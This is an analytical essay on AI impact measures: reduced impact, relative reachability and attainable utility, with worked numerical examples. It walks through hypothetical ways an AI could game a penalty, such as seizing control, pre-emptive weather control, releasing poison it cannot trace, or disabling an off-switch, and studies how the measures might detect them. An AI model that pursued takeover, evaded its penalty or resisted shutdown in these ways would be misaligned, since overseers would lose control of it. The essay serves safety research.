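Whether the designers can meet both conditions depends on the formula. With Armstrong and Levinstein's $R$, a takeover that left most variables to chance might score only one billionth, so $\mu$ would have to be at least a billion to deter it. At that weight, doubling the probability of one cell in a billion also adds a penalty of 1, which may rule out every useful plan. With total variation, the same takeover could have a penalty near 1 at an ordinary weight. Christiano's arithmetic is therefore sound, but his reply needs a different formula from the one Armstrong and Levinstein later suggested.

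Armstrong accepted that Yudkowsky's scenario could happen if none of the variables registered the nanomachines and the penalty averaged deviations over time. *The mathematics of reduced impact* instead penalised the largest deviation at any moment, so that an AI which seized control could not lower its penalty by tidying up afterwards. Armstrong and Levinstein also say that the method has to catch the AI before it makes sweeping changes, since an AI that already controlled the world could set the variables to any values it liked. Another commenter objected that any useful AI will make the world look very different in a hundred million years, even if everything goes well, so the largest deviation would be very high whatever the AI did. The commenter proposed giving later deviations less weight.

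Yudkowsky raised the worry again in the Arbital article, this time for an AI that carries out several tasks. During the first task, the AI might set up a system to control the weather so that its later actions would no longer disturb the weather. Christiano's argument covers only a single choice with a bounded payoff. If weather control has a one-off penalty of 1.5 but saves 0.2 on each of ten later tasks, the AI gains 0.5 overall, unless the designers also limit the total payoff across all the tasks.

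### Butterfly effects

Christiano's example of an easy coarse-graining was the world outside a well-insulated box over the next hour, after which the operators sterilise the box and look inside. Yudkowsky replied that even this box would leak, because different transistors firing would disturb the surroundings slightly and the disturbance would grow. In his illustration, an AI that only answers questions displays the word "yes", which makes somebody sneeze, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The AI realises this, breaks out of its box and destroys Florida in the way that most resembles a hurricane.

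Christiano judges impact by the AI's own beliefs when it chooses. The sneeze may prevent a hurricane, but if the AI can't foresee that, it assigns a hurricane the same probability with or without the sneeze, so there is no change to penalise. Armstrong and Levinstein take the same view of an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. Because the voter had apricots instead of biscuits, Alice wins instead of Bob. They would still call the breakfast low impact, since any number of minor events could have swung the vote and nobody could have predicted that this one would.

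The measured impact depends on the order of the calculation. Suppose a hurricane has a 10% chance of striking a city this year whether or not the AI runs, but the AI's tiny disturbances completely reshuffle the weather. An AI that estimates the two probabilities and then subtracts gets 0.1 − 0.1 = 0. An AI that instead calculates the probability that the worlds with and without it will differ gets 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. *The mathematics of reduced impact* specifies the first method for this reason.

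Naiff and Goel agree that only predictable impact should count, because lifting a finger now could change the weather, delay somebody's conception by seconds and so alter who is born. But their example formula, the expected size of the largest difference in any feature, compares the two worlds before averaging. If the features include thirty fair coin tosses that come out independently in the two worlds, at least one will almost certainly differ, so the result is nearly 1 even if the AI has no influence on the odds.

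Christiano supported the argument with a simplified model of a hurricane. A million small events each happen or fail to happen, and the hurricane forms if the number that happen is odd. Changing any one event always changes the outcome. But if even one of the other events is a fair coin toss, the chance of a hurricane is 50% whatever the AI does. If none of them is a fair toss, the result depends on how well the AI can predict them. When the AI has a probability $p_i$ of being wrong about event $i$, and these errors are independent, reversing one event that it controls shifts the probability of a hurricane by

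$$\prod_i (1 - 2p_i)$$

where the product runs over all the other events. If the AI is 99.99% sure of each of them, the shift is about $10^{-87}$, which is zero for every practical purpose. If it is 99.99999% sure of each, the shift is about 0.82. Christiano thought such detailed knowledge outlandish for any realistic chaotic system.

The commenter wedrifid objected that the "background probability" of a hurricane exists only in somebody's ignorance, and that the sneeze really does make the difference. This is true, but Christiano's penalty uses the AI's beliefs, ignorance included. A second example from wedrifid was harder to answer. Somebody asks the AI whether a certain program ever halts. The answer proves a theorem that leads to new physics, and then to a new technology for producing energy. The AI can foresee all of this, and also that refusing to answer would reveal how important the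 answer was. Whatever it does, it expects to change the world, so it has a reason to do something drastic to limit the change. Yudkowsky endorsed the example, saying that a single predictable effect of this kind was enough.

The second example isn't chaotic, so the defence based on ignorance doesn't apply, and Christiano relied on the coarse-graining instead. The AI writes its answer into a register (a small piece of computer memory), the operators destroy the rest of the machine, and they read the answer only after the hour is over. The answer's consequences then fall outside the description and carry no penalty. Yudkowsky asked whether this amounted to giving the AI a goal that ignores everything after the next hour, limiting the length of its output, and blowing up the computer, in which case none of the safety came from measuring impact. Christiano more or less agreed. He called the proposal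 a way to formalise "stay in the box" and said his argument was only meant to show that butterfly effects were not an obstacle.

Christiano seems to be right on that narrower point. If the AI compares probabilities and cannot predict the chaos, butterfly effects add almost nothing to the penalty. But as Yudkowsky's question showed, the description in the example kept the penalty low by leaving out all future use of the AI's answer, and Christiano admitted that an AI could choose its answer maliciously.

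Armstrong hoped to cover more of the world with chaotic variables, ideally ones that are unpredictable after small disturbances but fairly predictable after large ones. The AI could then do minor things freely, and the measure would still detect a takeover. The Dow Jones index might be a poor choice, because the AI could work out that news of its own success would move the share price of the company that built it. It would then predict a large deviation and do nothing. The volatility of the index might be better. Armstrong called the list of requirements "a tall order". In the derivation above, each unpredictable variable also splits the cells again, so with the largest-gap formula, the chaotic variables that let the AI act freely also shrink the penalty for a takeover.

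The Arbital article has a different concern about counting only foreseeable effects: an AI might release poison into the environment on the grounds that it doesn't know who will be hurt. Whether the penalty allows this depends on the variables. Suppose the poison will kill exactly ten people at random out of a million, and nobody would otherwise die of it. If the designers list each person's survival as a separate variable and compare the variables one at a time, the largest gap is 0.00001. If they list the number of people poisoned, its value goes from 0 to 10 with certainty and the gap is 1. Here the coarser variable gives the better answer. (An AI that deliberately works through effects missing from its description is a separate problem.)

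### Chaos in coarse features, and agents that choose their own

Lindner and colleagues object to using coarse features to prevent inaction. They illustrate the appeal of such features with an AI that forecasts demand for an online shop, which can use broad totals instead of modeling every potential customer. But coarser features don't make the world less sensitive to small disturbances, and the effects can show up in the coarse features too. For example, rounding the air pressure in Dhaka to the nearest ten units does not help if a small disturbance eventually determines whether a storm passes over the city.

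The objection is strongest against measures that compare single predicted futures, which heavily penalize even everyday actions such as moving around. If the penalty's weight is low enough to permit those actions, it may also permit real damage, because the penalty does not distinguish damage from the chaotic effects of ordinary actions. The objection is weaker against Armstrong's proposals, which already compare probabilities, as Lindner and colleagues recommend.

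Using probabilities doesn't remove the dependence on what the agent knows, however. In Christiano's model, the effect of the same action went from negligible to a shift of 0.82 because the AI became better at predicting the other events. A more capable agent can therefore face a higher penalty for the same behaviour under the same description. Armstrong and Levinstein note that the AI's limited ability to predict makes their method easier to apply. Lindner and colleagues reply, in effect, that this limit is undesirable because an agent has to predict side effects to avoid them.

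Their second objection is that an advanced AI might predict better if it changed its own features, and the designers would then lose control over how finely it distinguishes states. Armstrong had been more hopeful about this in 2012. *The mathematics of reduced impact* describes two gases in neighbouring compartments of equal size, just before somebody removes the partition. The average pressure is worth tracking, but the two separate pressures are of little use for predicting what happens next. An AI that cannot track every particle also has to work with averages like this, and Armstrong suggested that its choice of averages could define which information is important.

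But an AI picks averages that help it predict, and these may not be the ones people care about. They can also change as the AI improves. The shop's AI might begin with total demand and later find that it forecasts better by modelling each customer. If its penalty uses its current features, one customer switching from tea to coffee could then count as a change, even though total demand stays the same.

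In Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal, the designers choose the variables and the AI only estimates their values, so the AI could model customers individually while the penalty still used total demand. This answers the second objection as long as someone can still calculate the old variables from the new model. Adding up each customer's demand gives total demand, but many variables would be harder to recover, particularly if the new model described the world in terms of quarks instead of atoms.

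## Whether features can be chosen without knowing human values

Armstrong and Levinstein's variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, look neutral because nobody has to say what is good or bad to write them down. A fully value-neutral measure would need a rule that produces such a list without any information about what people care about. Several researchers doubt that a useful rule of this kind exists. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

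1. A useful impact measure has to ignore some differences between states and count others.
2. The laws of physics do not determine which differences should count.
3. What humans care about does determine this.
4. So a useful measure needs information about human values.

The earlier examples support the premises. A measure that counts every particle cannot distinguish between actions, and the vase matters more than the air only because somebody wants it intact.

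But the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because the premises show only that human values would be enough to sort the differences, not that nothing else could sort them nearly as well. Possible substitutes include how hard a change is to reverse and whether a person could perceive it.

### The bucket of water

Armstrong's *Reversible changes* (2019) tests reversibility with a thought experiment. A robot has to cross a shallow pool, and the fastest route is to run straight through, kicking a bucket of water into the pool on the way. The water in the bucket has a slightly different balance of salts from the water in the pool. Armstrong asks whether the robot can undo the kick.

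If people care only about having roughly a bucketful of water, the robot can refill the bucket from the pool. If they care about the exact balance of salts, restoring it takes a lot of work. If they care about the exact molecules, the robot can never restore them.

Discounted reachability quantifies this. Suppose a state that takes $n$ steps to reach has a reachability of $0.99^n$, refilling the bucket takes 5 steps, and restoring the salts takes 200. If we consider only the original bucketful, kicking the bucket reduces its reachability by 0.05 if the description records volume, by 0.87 if it also records salts, and by 1 if it records molecules. If the kick gains the robot 0.5 in task reward and the penalty weight is 1, the robot kicks the bucket under the first description and goes round it under the other two.

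Armstrong then supposes that the water might be ordinary, carefully salt-balanced for an industrial process, or left from the last bath that somebody's adored husband took before he died. The ordinary water and the bath water could be physically alike, so a measure computed only from the bucket and the pool gives both the same penalty. The robot tips out the bath water if the measure describes water by its volume, and won't disturb any bucket if the measure describes water by its molecules.

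Armstrong argues against having a robot leave every bucket alone as a precaution, because almost any action could do large, irreversible harm according to some possible utility function, and a robot that avoided all such actions would do nothing. The robot has to distinguish cases where kicking the bucket is forbidden, allowed or required, and Armstrong thinks only human preferences separate them.

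Two commenters proposed ways to avoid relying on human preferences. Michael Cohen suggested that for most goals, a new bucketful with the same salts is about as good as the old one, so the loss is roughly the effort of mixing it again. A measure averaged over many goals might then give more protection to mixtures that are harder to remake, though Cohen was very unsure of this. Donald Hobson proposed looking at later consequences. If the wrong salts would make a nuclear reactor explode, spilling the water predictably affects a large amount of energy, unlike spilling ordinary water.

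Both ideas handle the industrial water well. Neither protects the bath water, because it is cheap to replace with chemically identical water and losing it affects very little energy. A detailed enough description would include the widow's grief, since grief is a change in a brain. But learning a phone number also changes a brain, and a value-neutral measure has no basis for giving grief more weight. So these substitutes work when a thing's importance shows up as cost or physical consequences, but not when it depends on what the thing means to someone.

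### Air molecules and poisonous gas

Krakovna has considered perception as another substitute. If an agent can't perceive individual air molecules, all their arrangements look the same to it, as they do to people. This removes much irrelevant detail that Krakovna expected would otherwise dominate even a measure based on random auxiliary rewards.

People can't perceive some poisonous gases, so an agent limited to human senses would describe a safe room and a room full of carbon monoxide in the same way. The resulting deaths would be visible, so an impact measure that covers future effects could still count them if the agent predicted them. But an agent whose world model has no variable for the gas can't make that prediction.

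Better sensors solve only part of this problem, because someone still has to decide which readings matter. An instrument that detects carbon monoxide may also record humidity and harmless traces of perfume. Carbon monoxide matters because it kills people and people want to live. Human perception is a rough guide to what matters, but it misses invisible dangers.

Krakovna concluded that it might be impossible to design a measure that is both useful and truly value-neutral. In the AXRP interview, she credited this point to Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, and said that making a measure value-neutral was "not necessarily that important".

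### A list that is deliberately too long

Yudkowsky agrees that the line between important and unimportant variables depends on human values. Arbital's *Value-laden*, an article on categories that nobody can apply reliably without complicated information about human goals, gives the example of a cancer cure. It probably isn't very important if the cure raises a patient's thyroid-stimulating hormone by 5%, but most people would think it important if the cure raised serotonin by 5% and significantly changed the patient's emotional state. An AI could predict both changes perfectly and still fail to identify which one people would mind.

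Yudkowsky proposes using a broad category of "any impact" instead of looking for the exact line. This category could include everything people care about, along with much that they don't, and might be far simpler to describe. Similarly, a library of every possible book contains less information than a library of one particular book, because the phrase "every possible book" completely describes the first library.

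A counting example shows how much including irrelevant variables could shorten the designer's description. Suppose an AI's model has a million variables, of which 1,000 matter to people, with no pattern to which ones. Specifying exactly those 1,000 takes about 11,400 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If the designer may instead specify any list of 10,000 variables that includes all the important ones, about 6,700 bits are enough. A list of half a million takes about 1,000 bits, and a list of all the variables takes almost none. However, each irrelevant variable on the list is another thing for the agent to avoid disturbing, and if the list includes every variable, the agent tries to avoid disturbing anything in its model, whether or not it matters to people.

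A broad list also penalises effects that people wanted. In an example from Arbital, an AI paints all cars pink. It is fine if owners notice and gasp, but not if the paint consists of nanomachines that keep copying themselves and eat bystanders. A penalty on every consequence counts both effects, and an exemption for whatever follows from completing the task allows both. Under a broad penalty, an AI that cures cancer might even kill enough people to keep the death rate unchanged.

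Separating the gasps from the nanomachines seems to require the value information that the broad category was supposed to make unnecessary. Yudkowsky thought an abstract, value-free way to separate them might still exist, and that "few side effects" could have a simple core even if nobody had found it yet. Without such a method, designers could list a few permitted effects for each task and have the agent minimise the rest, or they could use the measure to alert operators to any large effect they hadn't approved. In either case people would still supply value information, but only about the effects of one plan.

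### How much information is enough

In the discussion of *Reversible changes*, Armstrong argued that an impact measure might need only simplified preferences, covering part of what people want, rather than a complete theory of human values, because people with very different values can agree on what counts as low impact. For example, two neighbours who disagree about politics and religion would both want the robot to spare the vase and ignore the air currents.

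Krakovna's reply to the bucket example shows that this information could go into the penalty's weights. The weight on the whole penalty can reflect how important the task is compared with the water, so it should be low if the robot is on its way to put out a fire. Separate weights on reachable states or auxiliary goals can reflect how much the water itself matters. With the earlier numbers, if keeping the bucket full has a weight of 1 and keeping its exact molecules has a weight of 0, the kick has a penalty of 0.05. This is less than the gain of 0.5, so the robot goes ahead with the kick. For the bath water, the designer sets both weights to 1, which raises the penalty to 1.05, and the robot goes round. If there is a fire, reducing the weight on the whole penalty to 0.1 lets the robot through even with the bath water.

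This accepts the argument's conclusion, since someone has to know about the husband to set the weights. Krakovna's condition was that a measure should require less information about preferences than learning human values in general, and Armstrong said that they then fully agreed. In the later AXRP interview, Krakovna was less certain that the condition would hold, but thought that keeping the low-impact part of the reward separate could make it easier for people to interpret.

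An agent may be able to infer some information about human values from its surroundings, without being told. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) point out in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. If a robot finds an intact vase in a room where Alice has been walking, it can infer that she took care not to break it. Their algorithm considers what Alice might have done earlier and finds the preferences that best explain the present state. In one simulated room, a simple penalty on changed features made the robot break a moving toy train at once, because this kept the train's location the same. With the algorithm, which gave the location no weight, the robot left the train alone.

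The algorithm failed when a vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. The robot broke the vase, because finding it intact was no evidence that Alice cared about it. When Alice's starting point was uncertain, the robot spared the vase, because some of her possible routes led past it. Shah and colleagues also note that their method would not infer that people want oxygen in the air, because human effort didn't put it there.

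In *AI, learn to be conservative, then learn to be less so*, Armstrong later suggested that an agent learn from what usually happens. He noted that people often eat the sushi they order and rarely put precious vases on unsafe conveyor belts. An agent could learn such regularities without a full account of human values. Armstrong expected the first version to be far too conservative, like an AI surgeon that hurts its patients to keep pain after operations at its usual level. Bath water with sentimental value would also be a hard case, because most buckets of water have none.

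An agent can also ask the user which features it may change. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018), the agent leaves a feature unchanged unless it knows that the user permits the change. In the paper's example, a robot has to turn off a switch and doesn't know whether it may dirty a carpet, move any of three boxes, or open or close any of three doors. Only four of these seven features are relevant, because the best plan would never change the other three, whatever the user allowed. So an agent can need much less information for one task than it would need to describe everything the user values. People can also provide this information through feedback on the agent's behaviour, as in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024).

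These experiments in inference and querying start from features somebody has already chosen, such as the number of broken vases or the state of the carpet. They help an agent decide how much each feature matters, but if the list omits carbon monoxide, the agent can't ask about it.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a problem related to missing features, in which a reward omits at least one of the things people value. All of these things compete for limited resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that under certain conditions, an agent that keeps optimising this reward eventually lowers people's overall utility below any given level, provided the omitted thing can fall far enough.

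One example is a recommendation system with four valued attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the system starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and no attribute can fall below zero. If the reward counts only revenue and engagement quality, weighted equally, the system ends at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0. The total falls to about 14.1, although 5 of each would have given 20.

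Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell see their results as support for impact avoidance, because a reward that refers to the full state can prevent this kind of loss. But an attribute missing from both the reward and the impact measure has no direct protection. A penalty on other variables might still stop the agent before it does much damage, so the theorem doesn't transfer directly to impact measures. Even so, an unnecessary entry mostly makes an agent overcautious, while a missing one could lead to severe harm, which favours Yudkowsky's overlong list over an attempt at an exact list.

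The disagreement is therefore about how much information about human values a description needs before its remaining errors stop mattering. If a few dozen broad entries, such as people's health, their property and the air they breathe, cover nearly every serious harm, then Armstrong's simplified preferences are enough. But if each new setting brings another case like the bath water, the list will grow until building it is as hard as learning human values in general. Researchers could test this by adding information about values in stages, trying each description in unfamiliar environments and checking whether the number of serious omissions levels off.

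Recent results with language models suggest that the answer depends on whether the information needed is general or personal. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 frontier models as agents on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of runs, the agent finished the task but also did something the user hadn't authorised, such as contacting the wrong recipient. The violation rate was 38.8% on tasks with an ambiguity and averaged 8.4% on the others. These models have learned much from text about what people usually care about, but they did worst when the right action depended on what a particular user meant. The benchmark didn't test impact measures, and some of the errors may have been carelessness. Still, the pattern resembles the bucket example, where a robot could know that people treasure mementoes without knowing that a particular bucket is one.

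### Harm to things and loss of control

In the comments on *Reversible changes*, Turner objected to the bucket example itself. He agreed that it was hard to look at the world and infer what would leave people minimally affected, but said that attainable utility preservation was never meant to do this. It is meant to stop an agent from taking power away from people, so that they can still get the agent to do what they want. A robot that spills the bath water has done something sad, but its owners can still correct it or switch it off.

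Armstrong replied that the robot's behaviour would still depend on which goals the designer included. If some of the random utility functions depend on salt content or exact molecules, the robot may spare a bucket it ought to kick, and if none do, it may kick one it ought to spare. Turner answered that the robot would go round the bucket, because kicking it would affect the attainable utility of most goals, and that leaving it alone carried no real risk. Armstrong accepted this for the pool, but said that other situations require the robot to do the equivalent of kicking the bucket, and that a robot that always refused to do so could not act at all.

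Turner has since distinguished between using impact measures to prevent catastrophic power-seeking and using them to discourage unwelcome side effects. Turner accepts that a full solution to side effects needs information about what things are and how much they matter, for example to treat running over ten cats as worse than running over two pigeons. Turner and Armstrong therefore have little left to dispute about the bath water example, but they still disagree about whether a measure can prevent a takeover without any information about human preferences.

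## Measuring impact by the ability to reach goals

Turner's confidence that a measure can stop a takeover without information about human preferences comes from a different definition of impact. In this view, an event has impact when it changes how well an agent can achieve its goals. *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (TurnTrout, 2019), which Turner posted under a username, gives the example of somebody jumbling stars that no one will ever be able to reach. This puts the universe in a very different state, but it has no impact because it doesn't affect anyone's ability to achieve their goals.

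Turner drew the same contrast in an online discussion with Krakovna and Shah, using two hypothetical choices. One rotates a forever inaccessible shell of the universe by 180 degrees, and the other ruins the planet except for what you personally need to survive. Relative reachability gives the rotation the maximum penalty, because every state with the shell in its old position is now out of reach. Attainable utility gives the ruined planet the larger penalty. Shah replied that relative reachability could get much the same benefit by describing only certain features of the state. If the description omits the shell, rotating it adds no penalty.

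But with attainable utility, the goals determine the coarse-graining, because states that offer the same prospects count as the same. Kaj Sotala, commenting on the post, gave the example of a pile of money fifty steps away. It makes little difference whether the money is in front of you, behind you or to one side, since you can walk over and pick it up. If the money is on the moon, moving it to Alpha Centauri makes no difference either, because you couldn't get it anyway.

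Turner therefore saw attainable utility as fundamentally different from relative reachability. To use relative reachability in the real world, an agent has to turn its observations into beliefs about the state of the world, using an ontology fixed in advance. It also needs to know how different two states are and which ones matter. According to Turner, attainable utility needs only a model that predicts observations, so "ontological problems disappear".

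### The 2018 formalism

In the version that Turner proposed in 2018, the agent chooses an action $a_t$ at each step and then receives an observation $o_t$, such as a camera image. The sequence of actions and observations so far is a history, $h$. A utility function $u$ gives each history a score from 0 to 1, and the agent's model $p$ gives the probability of each possible next observation. Attainable utility after an action is the expected score if the agent devotes the next $m$ steps entirely to $u$. The agent can calculate it by working backwards from the last step. With $j$ further steps to come after action $a$, the value is

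$$Q_u^{(j)}(h, a) = \sum_{o} p(o \mid h, a)\, \max_{a'} Q_u^{(j-1)}(hao, a')$$

Here $hao$ is the history $h$ followed by $a$ and $o$. The sum covers the observations the agent might receive, weighted by their probabilities, and the maximum picks the best next action $a'$ given what the agent has observed by then. After the last action, the score $u$ gives these steps replaces the maximum. The attainable utility $Q_u$ is the value for $j = m$. The formula contains no state $s$ and no distance between states.

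The penalty for an action compares two versions of the agent's plan. In one the agent takes the action and in the other it does nothing at that step. In both it then waits until the plan would have ended, so that delayed effects have time to appear:

$$\text{Penalty} = \sum_{u \in \mathcal{U}} 2^{-\ell(u)} \left| \mathbb{E}[Q_u(h_{\text{inaction}})] - \mathbb{E}[Q_u(h_{\text{action}})] \right|$$

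The set $\mathcal{U}$ contains every utility function that a computer program can calculate. The weight of each function $u$ depends on $\ell(u)$, the length of its program in bits. A goal with a 10-bit program has a weight of about one thousandth and a goal with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one millionth, so simple goals dominate the sum.

To set the scale, Turner imagined a device that uses a tiny amount of energy to make one paperclip. The agent divides each penalty by $N$ times the penalty for switching on this device, where $N$ is a budget the designer chooses. Doubling every penalty therefore leaves the scaled penalties unchanged. The agent can gain at most 1 from its own goal, so it never takes an action whose scaled penalty is above 1.

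In an example from the proposal, a robot stands beside a bucket of paint and a closet with a one-way door. The auxiliary set contains four equally weighted goals: paint on the floor, no paint on the floor, being in the closet, and not being in the closet. Tipping the bucket rules out having no paint on the floor, so the penalty is 1/4. Entering the closet rules out painting the floor and staying out of the closet, so the penalty is 1/2. If the robot's task is to paint the floor, $N$ is 1 and the paperclip's penalty is 0.5, tipping the bucket scores 1 − 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. Doing nothing scores 0 and entering the closet scores −1, so the robot tips the bucket and then stays put.

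The floor and the closet still came from somewhere, though. Someone chose four goals about them. If the designer lists both closet goals twice, the penalty for tipping the bucket falls to 1/6 while the penalty for entering the closet stays at 1/2. Using all computable goals is supposed to remove this choice, and Turner marked the demand for ontology-invariance as met. (On that checklist, a tick could mean anything from "probably true" to "provably true".)

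Turner proved that an action which changes how well the agent can do at its own goal also changes how well it could do at some other goal in $\mathcal{U}$, so every useful action gets some penalty. But the theorem doesn't establish whether large impacts get large penalties, and Shah read it as mainly showing a bias towards inaction.

### Splitting the vase into finer states

Turner said on AXRP that the random auxiliary goals in the early experiments were rewards for states, so the claim that descriptions don't matter is easiest to test on states.

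Suppose a description has $k$ states in which the vase is whole and $m$ in which it is broken. The whole states might record which way the vase faces, and the broken ones how the shards lie. The robot can move freely among the whole states and among the broken ones, and it can break the vase but not mend it. Before the smash it can reach all $k + m$ states, and afterwards only $m$. Undiscounted relative reachability therefore charges

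$$\frac{k}{k+m}$$

For attainable utility, suppose each auxiliary reward gives every state an independent random value between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. A patient agent can go to the best state within reach and stay there, so its attainable utility per step is roughly the highest value among the reachable states. The highest of $n$ such random values is $n/(n+1)$ on average. Breaking the vase never adds a reachable state, so the expected penalty is the expected loss:

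$$\frac{k+m}{k+m+1} - \frac{m}{m+1}$$

| Whole states $k$ | Broken states $m$ | Relative reachability | Attainable utility, random reward per state | Attainable utility, random reward for "whole" and "broken" only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.409 | 0.167 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.167 |

The same vase breaks in every row. Relative reachability varies by a factor of 9 between the second and third rows, and attainable utility with random state rewards varies by a factor of 45. So in this example attainable utility depends more on the description than relative reachability does, although it was meant to depend less.

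This could change what the robot does. In the earlier example, the short path through the vase was worth 1 and the detour 0.9. With a penalty weight of 2, relative reachability makes the robot take the detour under all three descriptions. Attainable utility does the same under the first two. Under the third, the short path scores 1 − 0.018 = 0.982, so the robot smashes the vase.

Dividing by the attainable utility of doing nothing, as in the scaled version of the measure, doesn't help. The three penalties become 0.25, 0.45 and 0.01, and the ratio between the last two is still 45. In general, the scaled penalty equals the relative reachability penalty divided by $m + 1$, so each extra way of being broken lowers it both by reducing the relative reachability penalty and by increasing the divisor.

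Unfortunately, the third row is the realistic one. A vase can be broken in far more ways than it can be whole, so a more detailed physical description tends to add more broken states than whole ones. With 100 whole states and 10,000 broken ones, the penalty for breaking the vase is about 0.01 under relative reachability and about one millionth under attainable utility. The attainable utility penalty is so small because a robot that can rearrange the shards at will has many broken states to choose from, and for a typical random reward, one of them is nearly as good as the best whole state.

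The last column shows that the state description affects the penalty through the way goals are drawn, not through the formula for attainable utility. If the designer draws one value for "whole" and another for "broken" before splitting the states, the penalty stays at 0.167 however fine the split. Krakovna made the same point with a goal that rewards having a vase in the room. That reward doesn't change when a new description distinguishes green vases from blue ones, whereas a random reward drawn after the split may be higher for one colour.

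Relative reachability allows a similar repair through the weights on states that Krakovna and colleagues suggest. If each of the nine broken states gets a ninth of the weight of the whole one, the penalty returns from 0.1 to 0.5. They also note that attainable utility becomes a generalisation of relative reachability if each state has its own reward, worth 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, and the agent can't reach the state again later in the episode. Turner's 2018 grid experiments used rewards for single board states, much like these. (Later experiments replaced them with auxiliary rewards from a trained encoder, a network that compresses images into embeddings.)

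### What histories remove and what they leave

Turner could reply that all this concerns the grid-world version, and that the 2018 formalism has no states to split. The difference is real, because an agent using histories only has to predict what it will see after each action. It doesn't have to decide whether its camera shows one vase or a heap of particles, how far a whole vase is from a broken one, or which of the two belongs on a list.

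But someone has to choose the camera. If goals give each image an independent random value, $k$ and $m$ are the numbers of whole and broken vases that the camera can tell apart, and the table applies unchanged.

Goals over whole sequences of images can make the problem worse. Suppose the robot will take ten more pictures and the camera shows only whether the vase is whole. After smashing the vase, the robot can produce only one sequence, with a broken vase in every picture. If it waits, it can produce eleven, because it can smash the vase before any of the ten pictures or never. If each sequence has an independent random score, the expected loss from smashing is 11/12 − 1/2, or about 0.42. With a slightly better camera that distinguishes two arrangements of the shards, the robot can produce 1,024 sequences after smashing the vase and 2,047 if it waits. The expected loss drops to about 0.0005.

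The set of actions also matters, and Turner's later work causes a problem for the 2018 version. Turner described an agent that watches a black-and-white image and flips one pixel at each step. If it flips the first pixel at the start, it "dies", and its later actions don't affect the image. With four pixels and three further steps, a surviving agent can produce 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 sequences of images, while a dead one can produce only one. If each sequence has an independent random score, dying lowers the expected best score from about 0.98 to 0.5, which is a large loss.

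However, the goals in the 2018 formalism score actions as well as observations. A dead agent can still choose its three useless actions in 64 ways, each of which counts as a different history, so its expected best score is also 0.98. For random goals of this type, dying has no more impact on average than flipping any other pixel. Turner concluded in the later work that the general tendency to keep options open is strong for goals over sequences of observations, moderate for goals over states, and absent for goals over actions and observations together.

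The 2018 proposal avoids this partly by stipulating that every goal scores zero if the agent has been switched off, so the measure always detects shutdown. But an agent stuck in a locked cupboard still receives observations, and there the proposal has to rely on its weights on goals. A short program can't give an unrelated score to each of a vast number of histories, so simple goals presumably depend on something simple, such as the brightness of the image, and ignore most of the actions.

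That makes the weights very important, and they depend on the programming language. If one language has a built-in command for recognising a vase and another doesn't, the goal of having a vase in view might take 20 bits to describe in the first and 40 in the second. Its weight would then differ by a factor of about a million. Such differences are limited because a program in one language can always include a translator for the other, but the translator may be long.

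Finally, the agent's model has to predict the effects of its actions. If it fails to predict that a falling vase breaks, it calculates no change in any $Q_u$ and the penalty is zero, as it would be for a feature missing from a list.

So using histories removes the state description, but the designer still has to choose the sensors, actions, model and weights. Turner attaches a similar reservation to his theory of why events matter to people. In a footnote to the 2019 post, he writes that any ontology will do as long as it can represent what you care about and isn't ridiculous, such as one in which everything is a single state.

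### Air molecules again, and the reply from power

Krakovna's worry that irrelevant detail would dominate a measure based on random goals applies here too. If most goals depend on the positions of air molecules, the few that depend on the vase will barely affect the average.

Turner answered that goals in the real-world version score the agent's observations, so different arrangements of air molecules would not by themselves change the agent's behaviour. Turner's more important reply was that the content of the goals hardly matters, because money, energy and freedom from interference help with nearly any goal, including silly ones. An action that gains or loses the agent a lot of power therefore changes attainable utility for nearly every goal. Turner called power a common currency for achieving utility, and conjectured that, for this reason, a random set of goals would work for advanced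 agents.

In the off-switch example from 2018, a robot can stand in the left, middle or right square, and there is one auxiliary goal for each. A person is 95% likely to switch the robot off, after which it scores zero on every goal. If the robot disables the switch, it can reach any square, so all three attainable utilities rise from 0 to 1 in 95% of cases and the penalty is 0.95. Dividing by the paperclip penalty of 0.5 gives a scaled penalty of 1.9, which exceeds the budget of 1, so the robot leaves the switch alone. The penalty would be the same if the goals were three arrangements of air molecules that the robot could bring about, instead of three squares.

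The reply works less well for the vase. Suppose there are 1,000 equally weighted goals, of which 990 depend only on the air and 10 depend on the vase. Smashing the vase lowers attainable utility by 0.5 for each of those ten goals, so the average change across all 1,000 is 0.005. If the robot instead takes over the building and all its machinery, and this raises its attainable utility by 0.1 for every goal, the average change is 0.1, twenty times as large. Krakovna's objection seems right about ordinary side effects, and Turner's reply seems right about gains in power.

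Turner once suggested an extreme version of the idea, in which the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on. Krakovna agreed that the objection about air molecules doesn't apply to it, since that goal isn't random. But breaking a vase doesn't make the robot any less likely to stay on, so this version would not protect the vase.

Measuring only total power can also miss changes that remove some options and add others. Krakovna and colleagues discuss empowerment, a measure of how much control an agent's actions give it over future states. If a robot replaces the sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase, it loses some options and gains others, so its empowerment could stay the same even though the sushi is gone. Attainable utility can detect this swap because it adds up the change for each goal separately and doesn't let gains cancel losses. But it needs a goal that concerns sushi, which again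 raises the question of which goals to include.

The idea that power helps with most goals has good support. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) treats resources, information and cognitive enhancement as clear ways of increasing an agent's power to achieve its goals. In chess, for example, when a program that assigned random values to positions played against itself, the versions that searched further ahead consistently beat the others. A move that leads to more positions is more likely to lead to one with a very high random value, so the versions that searched deeper tended to keep more legal moves available, which is also a good strategy in chess.

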